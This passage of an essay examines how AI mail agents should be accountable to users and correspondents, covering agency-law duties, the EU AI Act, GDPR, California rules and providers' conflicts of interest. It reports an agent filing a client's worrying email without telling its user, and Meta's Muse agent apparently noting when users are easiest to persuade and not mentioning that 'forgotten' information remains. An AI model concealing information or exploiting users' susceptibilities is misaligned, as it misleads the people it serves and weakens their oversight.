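Much of this would be true without an agent. People neglect their friends for years without noticing, and they keep no log of whose letters they meant to answer. In *I let Apple AI answer all my texts*, the writer Kate Lindsay, who often takes days to answer simple texts, describes trying to fix this by using Apple's suggested replies with her friends for a few days. The suggestions made her sound vague, confused and sometimes rude, though her slow replies hadn't been serving her friends well either.

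A human secretary would be hard to audit too. She might put off people who were once short with her on the phone, perhaps without realizing it. If Dana asked her about a decision from March, she would have to rely on memory, and her explanation could be as unreliable as a model's. Liu's participants judged a friend who had human help much as they judged one who had AI help, so using a secretary doesn't avoid that problem.

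An agent has advantages over a human secretary. It can record when each message arrived, how long it waited, and which messages ranked above it. Dana can rerun an old email with a different rule, which she couldn't do with a secretary who remembered the first time. If she finds a bad rule, she can change it for all 150 correspondents at once.

Those advantages depend on the product keeping such records and allowing such tests, and they cover only the agent's decisions. A good secretary can notice things Dana never asked her to track. She might mention that Ruth sounded tired on the phone, or that Dana hasn't had lunch with Ruth since spring. An agent could do some of this with the right instructions, but Dana would have to think to give them. And when Dana neglected Ruth's emails herself, she at least knew they were there.

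The fairest comparison is with how quickly Dana replied before she had an agent. Most of the data is already in her mailbox, which has the dates of Ruth's emails and her own replies for the previous year. If she used to answer within a day all year round, the agent's rule is a plausible cause, though so is Ruth's new job. If she was already taking nine days, the agent may only have continued her habit, and she would have to decide whether to keep it.

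## Who has to make the agent's conduct open to the user?

If Dana hired a person to handle her mail, that person would have a legal duty to keep her informed. In the United States and other common-law countries, this duty comes from agency law, the court decisions about people who act on behalf of others. American lawyers usually consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarizes those decisions. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it.

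### What a human agent owes

Three of the Restatement's rules matter most here. Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows the principal would want, or that are material to the agent's duties. Section 8.12 requires the agent to keep accounts and show them to the principal.

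Suppose a human assistant had read the email in which Dana's client of nine years doubted the second phase of their project, and had filed it without telling her. Dana would obviously have wanted to know about those doubts, so the assistant would probably have breached section 8.11. The duty to keep accounts would help her less. LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals* explains that this duty covers the principal's money and property, so the assistant would not have to account for 80 archived emails.

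These duties don't bind Dana's AI agent. Under the Restatement, agency arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. A computer program isn't a legal person, can't agree to anything in the legal sense, and has no money to pay damages. The company that runs the agent is a legal person, but it can argue that it only supplies software, like the maker of an ordinary mail program.

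### Putting the duties on the provider

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reviews several ways to apply these duties to AI agents. One is a general principle that an agent must put its user's interests ahead of anyone else's. More specific rules would require agents to tell users about possible conflicts of interest and forbid them to disclose information against users' interests. Another proposal is a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. Kolt argues that, to work, these rules would have to be built into both the design of agents and the regulations that govern them.

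The presumption of disloyalty would help Dana most, because she wouldn't need to prove that anything had gone wrong. If her agent kept showing her offers from one shop, the provider would have to justify that with records and tests, not just the model's own explanation.

One serious objection to the duty to inform is that it depends on what an agent knows, and Kolt points out that researchers still can't reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. A provider could avoid part of this problem by accepting a duty to disclose what its software recorded, such as every message the agent opened and what it did with each.

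Loyalty is harder to specify. Kolt says that translating it into rules for an AI agent is, on some level, the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people really have. Dana wants to keep her clients and stay friends with Ruth, so a duty to serve her interests wouldn't settle whose email she should see first. The provider's directors also have duties to the company, which may earn more when users buy more. And an agent loyal only to Dana could mistreat the people who write to her.

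A narrow duty to keep a record, hand it over, and disclose who paid the provider seems more promising than a general duty of loyalty. A court could easily decide whether a provider had done these things, but would struggle to decide whether an agent had been loyal to its user in a particular case.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the European Union or California rules in the table gives people a general right to read the rules an agent uses to sort ordinary mail, though some provide part of what Dana or her correspondents would need.

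| Law | What the user can demand | What a correspondent can demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| EU AI Act, disclosure (since August 2026) | Notice that she is dealing with AI | Notice that an AI agent is writing, and for whom |
| GDPR, access to data | A copy of the data about her, including the agent's notes | The same for data about him, with exceptions |
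| GDPR, automated decisions | The logic of decisions with serious effects on her | The same for decisions about him |
| California, automated decisions (from January 2027) | The logic of a large business's decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing | The same for decisions about him |

The AI Act's rules on oversight and logs are close to what Dana would want. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and stop the system. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which companies must generally keep for at least six months. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or policing, and sorting a consultant's mail isn't listed as a high-risk use. The rules for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)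 then amended the Act, and the European Commission now gives the date as December 2, 2027.

Dana could bring her agent under these rules without meaning to. If she advertised a job and had the agent filter the applications, she would be using a general-purpose product for a high-risk purpose. Under the Act, she could then count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties.

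The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more useful to her now. Under Article 15, a person can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, and the company normally has a month to respond. OpenAI's dots became available in the European Economic Area on December 2, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*. Users there probably can't read a dot's memories in the app, but they can request the notes about themselves under Article 15. OpenAI could withhold parts to protect other people, and those parts might include much of what the dot had noted about a user's clients.

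Such a copy would show Dana the notes but not necessarily how the agent used them. The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. Archiving an email rarely has effects that serious, though archiving a job application might.

A 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, indicates what a good explanation would contain. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how her data had been used, not just a complex formula. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A paired test would give Dana's correspondents that kind of answer. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's rules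 on access and automated decisions in November 2025, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on them.

Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgment in decisions about employment, contract work, lending, housing, education or health care. A person affected can ask how the system worked and how the business used its output. Dana's consultancy is almost certainly too small for the rules to apply, and her agent's provider isn't deciding whether she gets a job or a loan. The rules could apply if a large company used a similar agent to choose between freelancers. California residents already have a separate right to obtain the personal information a large business has collected about them, including inferences it has used to build a profile.

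The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a right to see the rules, because it requires online platforms to explain the main factors that determine what their recommendation systems show people. Dana's morning summary also ranks items, but a private mailbox isn't an online platform, so the requirement doesn't apply. If mail agents had to meet a similar requirement, she would at least know whether deadlines, past replies or payments from businesses affect the order.

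### When the provider has something to gain

The provider writes the agent's default rules, keeps the records that would reveal a problem, and may profit from some of the agent's choices. Under section 8.02 of the Restatement, a human agent may not take a material benefit from a third party for work done on the principal's behalf. Section 8.06 allows an exception if the agent discloses the important facts and the principal then consents to a specific act or type of act. If Dana's human assistant took a commission from a shop, a vague sentence in his contract would probably not excuse him. No equivalent duty clearly applies to Meta's planned fees on transactions through Muse.

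Companies have made promises that reduce some of these conflicts.

| | Advertising | Training | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse conversations and stored information don't go to its ad systems | On by default; excludes interactions that contain private messages | Users can read Muse's record and files; Meta could still access the data in October |
| OpenAI | Doesn't use dots' data to target ads, but hasn't ruled out ads in dots | Users can decide | Users have an activity view; business customers can choose zero retention |
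| Anthropic | Said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads | Consumers can decide | Duet reports on its own tasks |

Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) shows why promises about advertising aren't enough. According to Muse's internal instructions, the agent tries to infer goals that users haven't stated and notes which prompts work on them, for example, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The instructions also direct agents to remove names and other identifying details from what they learn, then share the lessons. Meta told Time that it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly between users' agents. Knowing when people are easiest to persuade is valuable to a company that earns fees when they buy something, even if it sends no data to an advertising system.

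The company also decides what the agent says about itself. When a user asks Muse to forget something, the message where she mentioned it may remain in the chat. Time found that Muse's instructions appear to tell it not to mention this. A human agent who knew that the principal thought the information was gone would have a duty under section 8.11 to correct her.

Time could report this because Meta lets users open Muse's instruction files. Meta deserves credit for being more open than the law requires. But few users are likely to read the files, and Meta could withdraw access at any time.

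OpenAI's position may change too. In January it said that ChatGPT's free and Go plans would have ads, but that Plus and more expensive plans, which include dots, would not, according to the Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality*. OpenAI told Digiday in December that it was focusing on the dots themselves before considering ads in them. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst Digiday interviewed, expects ads aimed at AI agents from 2027 and thinks OpenAI should have to disclose the incentives behind any ads that reach a dot. That disclosure would matter a great deal to Dana, because she might never see the ad, only the designer her agent recommended.

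Some promises have legal force because, in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its product. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the* reports that Facebook, now Meta, settled with the commission over its privacy promises in 2011 and faced a $5 billion penalty in 2019. If Muse archived mail and left it out of the full record that Meta promises users, Meta could face action again. A precise promise is therefore more useful to Dana than a general assurance about trust.

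Protecting a user's data can reduce what she can check. Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers business customers a zero-retention option, under which its servers store nothing. That protects a company's mail from OpenAI, but OpenAI then has no record to hand over when someone asks why a client's message disappeared, so the customer would have to keep its own.

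### When an employer is the second principal

Suppose Priya manages projects at one of Dana's client firms, and her employer supplies her agent and controls her mailbox. If the employer can read the agent's log, it may learn that Priya moved a meeting for a hospital appointment. A fuller record of the agent's decisions would help Priya oversee it, but would also help her employer watch her, because it would reveal more than the log, such as a note that she tends to put off her manager's emails.

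American employers can generally read mail on their own systems, but European law gives workers more protection. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had monitored his messages, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether he had received proper notice beforehand. Under the GDPR, Priya could also ask her employer for the log entries about her. From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules would require her employer to tell workers before using an AI system designed to evaluate their performance.

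The agent may also have to act when its two principals disagree. Suppose Priya asks it to arrange a talk with her manager about a raise, but the employer has instructed all its agents to postpone such talks until it sets the budget on March 1. Under section 8.06, a human agent acting for both sides in a negotiation would have to tell each side about the other and disclose facts that would reasonably affect their judgment. Priya would want to know that such talks were postponed until March 1. But under OpenAI's published ranking, the employer's instruction could override hers, and she might see only that her manager had no free time in February.

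A fair arrangement would let the employer see what the agent sent and which permissions it had, but require anyone opening its notes about Priya to give a reason first. She should be able to see who opened them and when. The agent should also tell her when an employer's rule has blocked her request, even if it can't give the details.

### What correspondents can claim

Correspondents' clearest right is to know that they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the AI Act has required this since August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to agents that manage correspondence. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, which it could do with a label at the top of an email. A line in the terms of service or a hidden watermark isn't enough. The guidelines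 aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The duty falls on the provider, so it applies even when the user is a private person writing to friends. It can also apply to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce, though incidental or unforeseeable use isn't enough by itself. If Dana lives in the United States and her agent writes to a client in Lyon, the provider may have to make sure the client knows.

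A message needs no such notice if a person has properly reviewed and sent it. This exception covers a draft that Dana reads and corrects, but probably not one her agent sends under a standing permission. A draft she approves without reading is harder to classify. The European Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review shouldn't be used to avoid the rule. Yet on paper, a person had reviewed every dangerous command that Anthropic's testers approved. The client in Lyon can't tell from an unlabeled email how carefully Dana read it.

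Article 50 would not have helped Dana's client of nine years, because no AI wrote to him. The guidelines exclude spam filters because the filters don't interact with people, and an agent that only archives his message probably falls outside the rule for the same reason.

The GDPR might help him more, if it applies to Dana. She runs a business, so she can't rely on the exemption for purely personal activity. He could ask her for the data she holds about him, and her answer might have to include the agent's note that he is "relaxed about reply times". He could then correct it, but he would first have to suspect that the note existed. Dana should mention in her privacy notice that a provider processes clients' mail for her, though few clients will read the notice.

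Ruth is in a weaker position, because Dana's emails with her are personal. She could try the provider instead. Time reports that Muse updates its pages about the people in a user's life every hour, including their shared history, disputes, and "tensions and alliances". Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* reports that the instructions call for a page on every person in the user's life. But Meta says it stores such data in a form it can't reasonably trace to her. Under the GDPR, a company that truly can't identify someone may not have to answer her request unless she supplies details that let it find her data. Storing the data this way protects Ruth from Meta, but it could also prevent her from finding out what Dana's agent has written about her.

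Telling correspondents more would expose Dana. If a small client asked why he waited 15 days for a meeting, a complete answer might reveal that she puts larger clients first, who they are, and that one of them had an emergency that week. Even a bare label could lower people's opinion of her, as Zhu and Molnar's experiments suggest. Dana has also never owed her friends an explanation of why she answers some sooner than others.

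Correspondents have the strongest claim to the facts they need to protect themselves. They should know that an agent may read their mail before Dana does, and how to reach her if it gets something wrong. She could have added a line to her signature saying that software sorts her mail and asking anyone who gets no answer within a week to call. Her client of nine years would have had a reason to call, and Dana wouldn't have had to reveal anything about how she ranks her clients.
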